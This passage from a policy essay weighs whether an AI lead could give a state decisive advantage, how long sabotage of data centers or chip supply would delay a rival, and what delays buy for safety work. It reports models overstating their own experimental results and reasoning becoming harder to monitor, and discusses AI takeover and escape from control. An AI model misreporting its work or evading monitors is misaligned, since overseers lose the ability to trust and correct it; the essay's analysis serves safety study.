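Theft could matter more in future than ordinary copying. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, and a company that used its best system only for its own research would not be selling them. A spy who stole the model would not need that access but would still need chips to run it. Qi thinks that American companies' efforts to prevent copying, together with self-improving AI, may be changing how the competition works.

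### Turning research into weapons

A superintelligence might design a new weapon in an afternoon, but an army would still have to build it, test it and learn to use it. In the volume from Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon points out that carrying out even brilliant ideas for drone swarms would require factories and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. In the same volume, Karl Mueller assumes that armies and major economies would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely.

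Developing and fielding a new weapon can take more than a decade. The US government awarded the main contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015. AI could remove many causes of delay, and robots could eventually build factories faster than people do. But existing factories would have to make the first robots, and a seven-month head start leaves little time for that.

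Software is quicker to deploy than hardware, so a leader could use a new cyberweapon soon after inventing it and might achieve subnuclear dominance early. A strategic monopoly would probably take much longer, because the systems most likely to defeat a nuclear power, those that find submarines and stop missiles, would require large amounts of new equipment.

An overwhelming industrial advantage would take even longer to build. If two economies started at the same size, and one grew by 30 percent a year while the other grew by 3 percent, the faster one would need about ten years to become ten times as large as the other. By then, a rival that was months behind in AI would have had plenty of time to automate its own economy.

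The leader would probably have to use its head start to stop rivals from developing AI if its dominance were to last. It would have to choose to do this as well as have the technical ability. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. Its arsenal was small, and American leaders did not want another war. A superintelligence would offer more options than a few bombs, but its owner would still have to be willing to use them.

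### Whether nuclear forces would survive

Fearon's main argument is that even a huge advantage in AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. A state once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a state with nuclear weapons can destroy them even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States, for all its wealth, has not persuaded North Korea to give them up.

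Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake, and few governments care about anything more than their own survival.

To overturn nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed an enemy's whole nuclear arsenal or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would need to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. Even a superintelligence might be unable to calculate the chance of success, because it would lack the necessary data. It also could not predict where a commander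 would go if he or she decided by a private coin toss.

Suppose a country has hidden 200 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is only about 13 percent. If the chance for each weapon rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82 percent, which still leaves almost a one-in-five chance that at least one survives.

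These figures assume that each weapon survives or fails independently. An attack on the system leaders use to give orders might disable many weapons at once, so that system is a more worrying weakness than the weapons' hiding places. Fearon expects such damage to be temporary, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate these systems more strictly from outside networks.

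A perfect defense looks even harder to build. Attackers can use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, and delivery systems other than missiles. Russia has responded to American missile defenses by developing a nuclear-powered torpedo.

Fearon makes a strong case that no leader could be confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear power, but it depends on states having time to respond. They can disperse existing weapons more quickly than they can build new submarines, which takes many years. The case is also weaker for China because the United States has several times as many warheads, which gives Chinese leaders more reason than American leaders to doubt that enough of theirs would survive.

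Fearon also concedes that there might be no defense if AI could control people's minds, or manipulate the leaders and officers who command nuclear weapons. But Fearon regards widespread mind control as fanciful, and argues that analysts who imagine any power that physics permits will always find a threat that no policy can stop. That is a fair warning about method, but it does not prove that every such power is impossible.

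Nuclear weapons protect only the countries that have them, and perhaps those countries' allies, so an AI leader could still dominate much of the world. It might also take disputed territory from a nuclear power, or press it for concessions too small to be worth a nuclear war. Fearon thinks a revisionist state with much better targeting could seize territory in some cases, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Such gains could change the balance of power without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

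### A race that no state wins

As Katzke and Futerman argued, AI that improved fast enough to put its developer far ahead of rivals would also leave little time to work out how to control it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that recursive self-improvement at full speed would most likely lead to a loss of control, and that the AI systems might win instead of any state.

This changes how a government should estimate the danger of a rival's dominance. Suppose it sees a 40 percent chance that a rival's recursion will be fast enough to bring a DSA and, if so, a 25 percent chance that the rival could control it. The rival then has a 10 percent chance of gaining a DSA, and there is a 30 percent chance that a fast recursion escapes everyone's control. With these invented numbers, joining the race would mainly add to the larger danger. A government that thought control was easy would reach the opposite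 conclusion.

### When belief is enough

A state may act to prevent a DSA that its rival was never going to get. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what AI can do. Those beliefs can change quickly. In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had upset estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

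Small differences in belief could also change a government's decision. In the earlier illustration, a state that thought being crushed would be five times as bad as a preventive war would attack if it saw more than a 20 percent chance of being crushed. Suppose it is certain that a rival with a DSA would crush it. If it gives each of the three steps to a DSA a 50 percent chance, the combined chance is 12.5 percent and it waits, but if it gives each step 60 percent, the combined chance is nearly 22 percent and it attacks. No existing evidence could show which of these estimates was right.

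Governments could reduce this fear without slowing AI down. Fearon recommends making nuclear forces better able to survive a first strike, which would give a state less reason to panic about a rival's lead even if it misjudged its size. These improvements could be expensive, and new weapons or faster launch procedures could create dangers of their own. More survivable forces also would not stop an AI system that had escaped human control.

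## How long sabotage would delay a determined state

Whether a government wanted to stop a rival's AI project because it feared domination or loss of control, it would need to know how much time an attack would gain. Nobody has publicly documented an attack meant to delay an AI project. The closest evidence comes from nuclear programs, which states have bombed and sabotaged since the Second World War.

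### Two destroyed reactors

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq could start it up. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the attack had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) argued that the attack had caused no substantial delay and might have sped the program up.

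They disagree mainly about what would have happened if Israel had done nothing. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make a year ranged from about 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and even the most compact bomb needs about 5. French technicians worked at the site constantly. Reiter thinks they or international inspectors would have noticed any attempt to divert plutonium, and that France would then have stopped supplying fuel. If the reactor was never going to produce a bomb, destroying it delayed nothing. The delay caused by an attack on a data center would be hard to estimate for the same reason, because nobody could be sure the project inside would have worked.

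Scholars agree more about what Iraq did next. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Reiter believes Saddam Hussein had already ordered a bomb in 1979, but also finds that Iraq put more resources into the program after the attack and hid it better. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes a similar finding from the Duelfer Report, the American investigation of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991.

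Kenneth Pollack, who served on the US National Security Council, defended Israel's 1981 attack on the grounds that it only had to delay Iraq until something else stopped it. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed did stop it. But Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later and lose.

In September 2007, Israel destroyed a second reactor, which Syria had almost finished building in secret. Syria is not known to have rebuilt it, so the length of the delay can't be calculated. An opinion article in 19FortyFive counts the attack as a success and notes that nobody found plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. That could mean Syria was further from a bomb than its reactor suggested. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult in any case.

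### Iran since Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made it. In 2012, the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials thought the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Skeptics inside and outside the government pointed out that enrichment had steadily recovered. According to MIRI, the worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. By late 2013, Iran had more than twice as many centrifuges as before the attack.

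Israel and the United States used far more force in June 2025, and officials soon gave very different estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported an early US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the delay was only a few months. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* collected other estimates from the following days. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission estimated a delay of "many years", and the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could enrich uranium again within months.

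Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026) gives a more useful estimate. Before the strikes, US agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to. Afterward they thought it would need nine months to a year, so the strikes added roughly six months.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding the ruined plants might take years, but making one bomb from uranium Iran has already enriched would take much less time. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment, and inspectors have not been able to verify where it is. For an AI developer, the equivalent of that stockpile would be its saved models and methods, which can be copied and are far easier to hide than uranium.

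The war that began in February 2026 did not change the American estimate. US forces mainly struck conventional military targets, and some analysts think few major nuclear targets were left that would be easy to destroy. So a second attack may gain much less time than the first.

These estimates may also be too low. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that Israel's killing of leading scientists had destroyed know-how and made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* puts more weight on the technical knowledge that survives.

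It is unclear whether Iran has tried harder since the strikes. In October 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found more road activity in 2026 than ever before at another site, the deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz. CSIS could not tell whether Iran had moved centrifuges there and doubted that the site was ready to enrich uranium.

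Iran's leaders may also want a bomb more than they did before. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* cites a report that US agencies think the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in one than his father and predecessor was. These are secondhand accounts of intentions, and Iran still denies seeking nuclear weapons.

The clearest harm from the strikes is that outsiders now know less about Iran's nuclear program. Iran has kept inspectors out of every site that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The IAEA also still does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran declared the day before the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could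 not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Threats and attacks have so far made Iran less willing to accept inspections, whereas supporters of MAIM expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them.

### What studies of many attacks found

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less successful, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came well before the threat was imminent, when attacks have the least support in international law.

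This finding suggests that an attack gains the least time when the danger is closest, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reserve deterrence for an emergency. But the evidence is thin. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) reviewed their data a year later in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* and counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, one on Iraq and one on Syria. Both countries had concentrated their facilities in one place and relied on foreign help. After the Osirak attack, France refused to help Iraq rebuild.

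They predicted that bombing Iran would achieve less. Iran had spread its program across many sites, might have secret ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild without much foreign help. The estimate of a six-month delay fits that prediction.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the nuclear program is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and has more invested in finishing, so an attack may even lead it to build a bomb sooner. The brief also warns that an attack can push a program underground and give everyone else a false sense of security.

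### How well the comparison fits AI

In most respects, the United States and China are much more like Iran than like Iraq or Syria. They have thousands of skilled researchers, many sites and enough money to replace what they lose. They are weaker in one respect, because both want advanced chips that only a few factories can make. Even the United States depends on a foreign supplier, TSMC, somewhat as Iraq depended on France.

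AI development is harder to delay than a nuclear weapons program. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling, whereas a bomb needs a fixed amount of uranium or plutonium. A state can also copy a model, which it cannot do with a reactor.

*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, points out that a state can attack a reactor only before it is "hot," or in operation. An attack on an AI project has a similar deadline. Once developers have finished a model and stored copies elsewhere, bombing the data center reduces how many copies they can run but does not destroy the model.

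Sabotage can still be effective after an AI system is built, because the system needs chips for as long as it runs. A finished bomb, by contrast, does not need the plant that made its fuel. If a state planned to use a million AI workers, destroying most of its chips would remove most of those workers, even if the model survived.

### What attacks on data centers have interrupted

The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 provide some direct evidence. They damaged three facilities, two of them in the United Arab Emirates, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon reported structural damage and loss of power. The Stack reports that water from fire suppression caused further damage and that the affected customers included banks.

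Amazon divides each region into "availability zones," groups of data centers kept separate so that a failure in one does not spread. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the attack took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline. According to the article, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Some services were disrupted for at least ten days.

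The attack shows that a few drones can disrupt computing across a region, even when its owner has planned for failures. Separating the zones, as Amazon does, protects customers well against a fire or a power cut, but less well against an enemy who can hit two zones on the same day. The attack interrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing. There is no public evidence that it interrupted the training of a frontier model, so it gives little indication of how long such a project would take to recover.

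Ukraine's experience shows how much preparation can help. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, its parliament changed the law to let the government move data to commercial cloud services. Microsoft, which helped with the move, later reported that an early Russian missile attack had targeted a government data center. Ukraine kept its services running from data centers elsewhere in Europe. However, moving records abroad is easier than moving a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips.

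### How many chips, and how quickly they grow

A few American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, but they do not keep it all in one place. If each building held 50,000 H100s, OpenAI's 2025 total of about 1.7 million would fill 34 buildings. Newer chips do several times as much work as an H100, so OpenAI might need fewer buildings, but an attacker would still face many more targets than Israel did in Iraq, where it destroyed a single reactor.

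A government could also replace sabotaged chips by taking over others in the country. If a dangerous project used a fifth of the country's AI chips and lost all of them, the government could take some of the remaining four-fifths. This would disrupt businesses and public services, and moving the work would take time, but a government that believed its survival was at stake would probably do it anyway.

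The stock is also growing quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold in 2025, doubling about every six months, and with heavy spending on new clusters this year, there is little sign that this growth is about to stop.

How quickly a state could replace destroyed chips depends on whether it has somewhere to put new ones. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI said it had set up a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. Most rebuilding would probably take longer. Large sites need a lot of electricity and specialized equipment, and after an attack on many sites, all their owners would need both at once.

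### A rough calculation of the delay

Suppose that a state's computing power doubles every *T* months. Destroying half of it puts the state back where it was one doubling ago, so the attack costs *T* months. Destroying 90 percent leaves a tenth, and it takes about 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold, so the attack costs 3.3*T*. In general, if the attacker destroys a share *f*,

delay = *T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)).

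With OpenAI's growth in 2025 as a guide, the doubling time *T* is six months. Losing half the chips would then cause a delay of six months, and losing 90 percent would cause a delay of 20 months. If growth slowed and *T* rose to 12 months, both delays would double.

Better algorithms shorten these delays. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate MIRI's treaty drafters cite, and a state's chips also quadruple each year, its effective training capacity grows 12-fold a year, doubling every 3.3 months. Losing half its chips would then delay it by only 3.3 months, and losing 90 percent would delay it by 11. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, MIRI's higher figure, the delays shrink to about 1.5 and 5 months.

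The formula also assumes that a state with fewer chips buys fewer new ones, but the supply of new chips depends on factories rather than on how many chips the state already has. If the attack leaves the factories and orders untouched, the deliveries planned for the next six months would equal the state's whole stock before the attack. The last column of the table shows how long these deliveries would take to replace the lost chips, if the state has enough buildings and electricity for them. All the figures are in months.

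| Share of chips destroyed | Growth resumes from what is left | The same, with algorithms improving threefold a year | Planned deliveries continue, with no better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (Stuxnet's share of centrifuges) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 6 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 20 | 11 | 5.6 |

If deliveries continue, an early attack delays a project less than a late one. Suppose a project needs four times its present computing power and would reach that level in a year. Losing half its chips today would delay it by only about a month, because the chips due to arrive over the year far outnumber the ones it lost. Kreps and Fuhrmann found the reverse for nuclear programs. An early attack might still discourage investors or persuade a government to give up, as may have happened in Syria.

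The calculation probably understates the damage to research. Progress in methods depends partly on experiments, which need chips. If labor and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumed, human researchers who lost 90 percent of their chips would work at about a third of their former speed. In an intelligence recursion, the researchers are AI systems that also run on chips, so the project would lose both labor and experiments and slow to about a tenth of its former speed. An attack would therefore slow a recursion more than it would slow ordinary research, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that a recursion is a good time to intervene. The effect would last only until the state replaced its chips or borrowed others.

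### Blocking the supply of chips

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, though they give no data. If they are right, cutting off new chips could matter more than destroying existing ones, because the targeted state could no longer count on planned deliveries.

Better algorithms would still limit the delay. Suppose a project needs three times its present computing power. With chips quadrupling and algorithms improving threefold each year, it would reach its goal in about five months. With no new chips, algorithms alone would get it there in a year. A complete blockade would delay the project by about seven months, and it would not delay a project that already had enough chips.

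Blocking the supply of advanced chips would also hurt many countries besides the target. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, so an attempt to cut them off could start a much larger conflict. Losing that supply would affect China less than the United States, because China already relies partly on its own chips and on smuggled ones.

### What would shorten the delay

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can go back to the last good one after an attack. They also track the model's performance closely, and MIRI thinks they could plausibly notice interference before training ended. If they noticed within a day, they might lose little more than a day's work. Damage that went unnoticed for two months could set them back two months, plus the time to work out which copies they could still trust. But an attack that depends on going unnoticed cannot easily also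 serve as a warning.

Attacks that damage hardware are hard to carry out on a large enough scale, because a country's AI chips come from different makers and belong to different organizations, and owners who noticed an attack could switch their machines off. Judging by the Stuxnet row in the table, a state would lose little if an attack reached only a small share of its chips.

A state that expected attacks could also spread its training over more sites. Wildeford and Delaney think this could make physical strikes much less effective. Distant chips exchange data slowly, so spreading them out would probably waste some computing power. Wasting a fifth would set the project back about two months at a six-month doubling time. A state that otherwise expected to lose half its chips would have good reason to accept that delay. A defender of MAIM who commented on their article suggests that states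 might agree to keep their computing power centralized so that each stayed exposed to attack by the others, but this would require a good deal of trust between them.

Hardening facilities against attack takes longer. Iran announced an underground centrifuge plant near Natanz in 2020, after suspected Israeli sabotage of a workshop above ground. Six years later, CSIS found that Iran was still building at Pickaxe Mountain. Data centers would be even harder to bury because they give off so much heat. A government could not harden them in an emergency, but one that started now might have some protected sites in a few years. CSIS concluded that bombing Iran every few months would be unsustainable. A large, partly hardened AI industry would require even more repeated attacks than Iran's program.

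Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned that AI might also defeat cyber sabotage. The state closest to superintelligence would probably have the best defensive tools, so this kind of sabotage might become less effective as its project became more dangerous. However, an attacker may need to find only one place where defenders have not installed their fixes.

### Continuous sabotage

These calculations treat sabotage as a single event, but states might repeat it for years. To keep a rival's computing power from growing, an attacker would have to destroy half of it every six months, because it doubles in that time. Destroying 11 percent every six months would only lengthen the doubling time to about seven months.

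Abecassis saw something similar in *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, two tabletop exercises in which people act out decisions by governments and AI companies. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides' progress. By April 2025, Abecassis had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even open strikes halt AI development in any game.

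Abecassis calls this a limited sample. The results also partly reflect what the games' designers and referees already believed about sabotage, because they decide how much damage an attack does and how soon the victim recovers. The games are better evidence of what players might try. Players often chose covert sabotage and then continued their own projects, which differs from the restraint that MAIM is supposed to produce.

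## What the added time could be used for

Sabotage, a treaty or a company's own restraint can postpone a dangerous AI system, but the system will be no safer when it arrives unless people use the delay to get better at controlling AI and withstanding its misuse. These abilities have to improve faster than the danger grows.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model of safe AI development from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most capable AI it has built so far, and its "safety range" is the most capable AI it could build and use safely. Development is safe only while the safety range is ahead of the frontier.

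### When a delay is worth having

Suppose the frontier is 10 points ahead of the safety range on some scale of ability. The frontier rises by one point a month and the safety range by half a point, so the gap grows by half a point a month. If development halts for six months while safety research continues, the gap shrinks to 7 points. If both then return to their old speeds, the gap is back to 10 after another six months. The halt still helps, because without it the gap would have been 13 when the frontier reached that level. To close the gap, the developer would have to halt for 20 months or permanently change one of the two speeds. If the halt stopped safety research too, the gap would stay at 10, and the halt would only delay the same danger by six months.

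So the value of a delay depends partly on how it comes about. An attack on a data center destroys chips that safety researchers could have used, whereas a rule can give them more computing power. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making AI more capable.

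The AI Futures Project also thinks time gained late in an intelligence recursion is more valuable than time gained early. Haste is more dangerous by then, and better AI systems are available to help with safety research. This supports saving deterrence for an emergency, as long as a threat made that late can still cause a delay.

The forecasters suppose, for illustration, that a full-speed recursion has a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover. Rules capping the risk each company could take might cut this to about 40 percent without letting China get ahead. That would remove nearly half of the risk, compared with the 30 percent assumed in the earlier threshold example. But an equally long delay gained through sabotage would probably remove less, because the rules would also push companies toward safer designs and sabotage would not.

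### Technical work

Alignment training has to produce good behavior in situations that the training did not cover, because nobody can rehearse an AI system's first real chance to seize power. Kutasov and colleagues reported some progress in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), a study of Anthropic's older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it on fictional dilemmas that it faced itself. Its misbehavior fell to about zero. Training models on Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

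Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." Lindsey reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if some kinds of training generalize and others don't. Researchers would then need to learn which kinds will work on models much more capable than today's, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how long that will take.

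Interpretability researchers have recently become less ambitious. Lindsey's team used to aim for a complete explanation of how a model works, but this proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). A year's delay might therefore be enough to produce useful tools, though probably not a full understanding of the models.

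Monitoring models may be getting harder. Developers often look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. A delay could help even without a new discovery, because developers would keep working with models whose reasoning they can still partly read.

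Security against theft also takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale, where a developer at the highest level can keep out a powerful state making its best effort. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that quick fixes could bring a company to level 4 or 5 within a few months.

### Social work

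Many protections depend on governments, hospitals and ordinary businesses more than on AI developers. Past projects give a rough idea of how long they take:

| Work | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Patching infrastructure | Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021 | A US review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer |
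| Biodefense | The first Covid-19 vaccines | About 11 months from the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorization of a fully tested vaccine, though an international coalition wants to cut this to 100 days |
| Regulation | The European Union's AI Act | More than three years from proposal to entry into force in August 2024, with many rules starting later |
| Verification | Equipment to monitor what a rival's data centers are doing | One to two years to get ready |
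| Treaties | The talks that produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972 |

The estimate for verification comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed agreement between the United States and China. Military defenses can take longer. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade, and the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031.

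AI could shorten some of this work by finding software flaws or designing vaccines. It would do less to speed up clinical trials, parliamentary debates or the growth of trust between rivals. But governments can do much of the work in parallel, and they can start before any delay begins. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* mentions a proposal to fund a network that could quickly distribute countermeasures against biological or chemical weapons. It also notes that governments have long been reluctant to spend scarce money on threats that may never materialize.

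### What a pause by one company buys

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the delay "very substantial," since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

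The six-week delay will probably postpone dangerous AI capabilities by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate as two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Eli Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is so low because only the large training run has stopped. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas on a smaller scale, so training of the next model will start later but use better methods. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. Other companies also carry on, so one of them might reach the same capabilities soon afterward even if Anthropic stopped all its research.

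Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the inadequacy of this offer left him nearly speechless. Even on his optimistic assumption that recursive self-improvement would pass through six more generations of Claude, the waits would add up to 12 weeks at most. But repeated waits still delay dangerous capabilities more than a single postponement does, because they slow each model's contribution to building the next.

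| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in training | 2–3 days |
| A 14-day wait after each new model, throughout the recursion | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work |
| The same with a wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months |
| A halt by the whole United States | About a year before China catches up |
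| An international agreement | Years, perhaps decades |

The first three estimates come from Lifland and the last two from the AI Futures Project. The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The forecasters put the American lead at only four to eight months, but they expect China to need a year to catch up because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. MIRI's treaty drafters estimate that catching up would take about half as long.

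Anthropic's other measures might matter more than the delay. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety. In Carlsmith's model, that could make the safety range grow faster permanently, whereas a six-week halt only allows it a short time to catch up.

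Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time the world needs. Amodei thinks a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, so making the risks "very small" would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. The mixed results on alignment training support Lifland's view that more time is needed, though they cannot show how many years it would take.

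### Whether safety research needs better models

Some researchers think slowing AI down would slow safety research just as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for this view: findings about weak models may not apply to stronger ones, and capable AI systems could do alignment research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher, but it disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

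Researchers would still have the existing models during a halt, however. Kutasov and colleagues learned something useful from older versions of Claude, and many questions about current models remain open. Most of the social work does not require more capable AI. The objection is more serious if a halt lasts long enough for researchers to exhaust what they can learn from the models they have.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which an agreement between the United States and China postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is meant to provide the benefit of stronger models without building a superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries let AI reach about the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s and then stop. Developers keep these systems in guarded data centers, where other AI systems monitor them, and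 use them to work on alignment.

Using AI systems for safety research would add far more labor, but people would have to trust the work of systems that might be misaligned. In Epoch AI's test, models already overstated the results of their own experiments. Precautions against misaligned systems would also have to work for years, and Astral Codex Ten accepts that they would fail against a superintelligence. MIRI's proposed halt would avoid this danger by stopping AI development much earlier, but researchers would then have to work on alignment without such capable AI help.

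### Accumulated chips and algorithms

A halt in training does not automatically stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better algorithms. If a country's stock of chips kept quadrupling each year and its algorithms kept improving threefold, its effective training capacity would grow 144-fold during a two-year halt. The AI Futures Project calls such unused computing power "dry tinder," because it could feed a very fast recursion if an agreement broke down.

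The country would have reached the same capacity without a halt, but after a two-year halt developers might make two years' worth of progress in a few weeks, with no time to study the systems in between. Whether the halt had been worthwhile would depend on how much safety researchers had achieved during it.

Governments could reduce the jump by limiting the chip supply as well as training. In the same example, holding the number of chips constant would cut the increase from 144-fold to ninefold. The increase would probably be smaller still, because researchers need chips for experiments. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) implies that halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of AI's time horizon. Governments could also let developers use a stockpile only in stages.

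*AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction," which would put both countries' chips at risk if the agreement collapsed. This resembles MAIM, but the two governments would accept it in advance, and it would be meant to keep a sudden race from starting with a large stockpile of chips.

A halt also becomes harder to maintain as the years pass. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the agreement falls apart, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, did when it expired in 2026. Another danger is cheating. The plan's forecasters think that inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a recursion. A long delay would also postpone any help AI could give against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.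 These considerations suggest finishing the work within a decade or two, much longer than sabotage alone is likely to provide.

### Training AI to fight rivals

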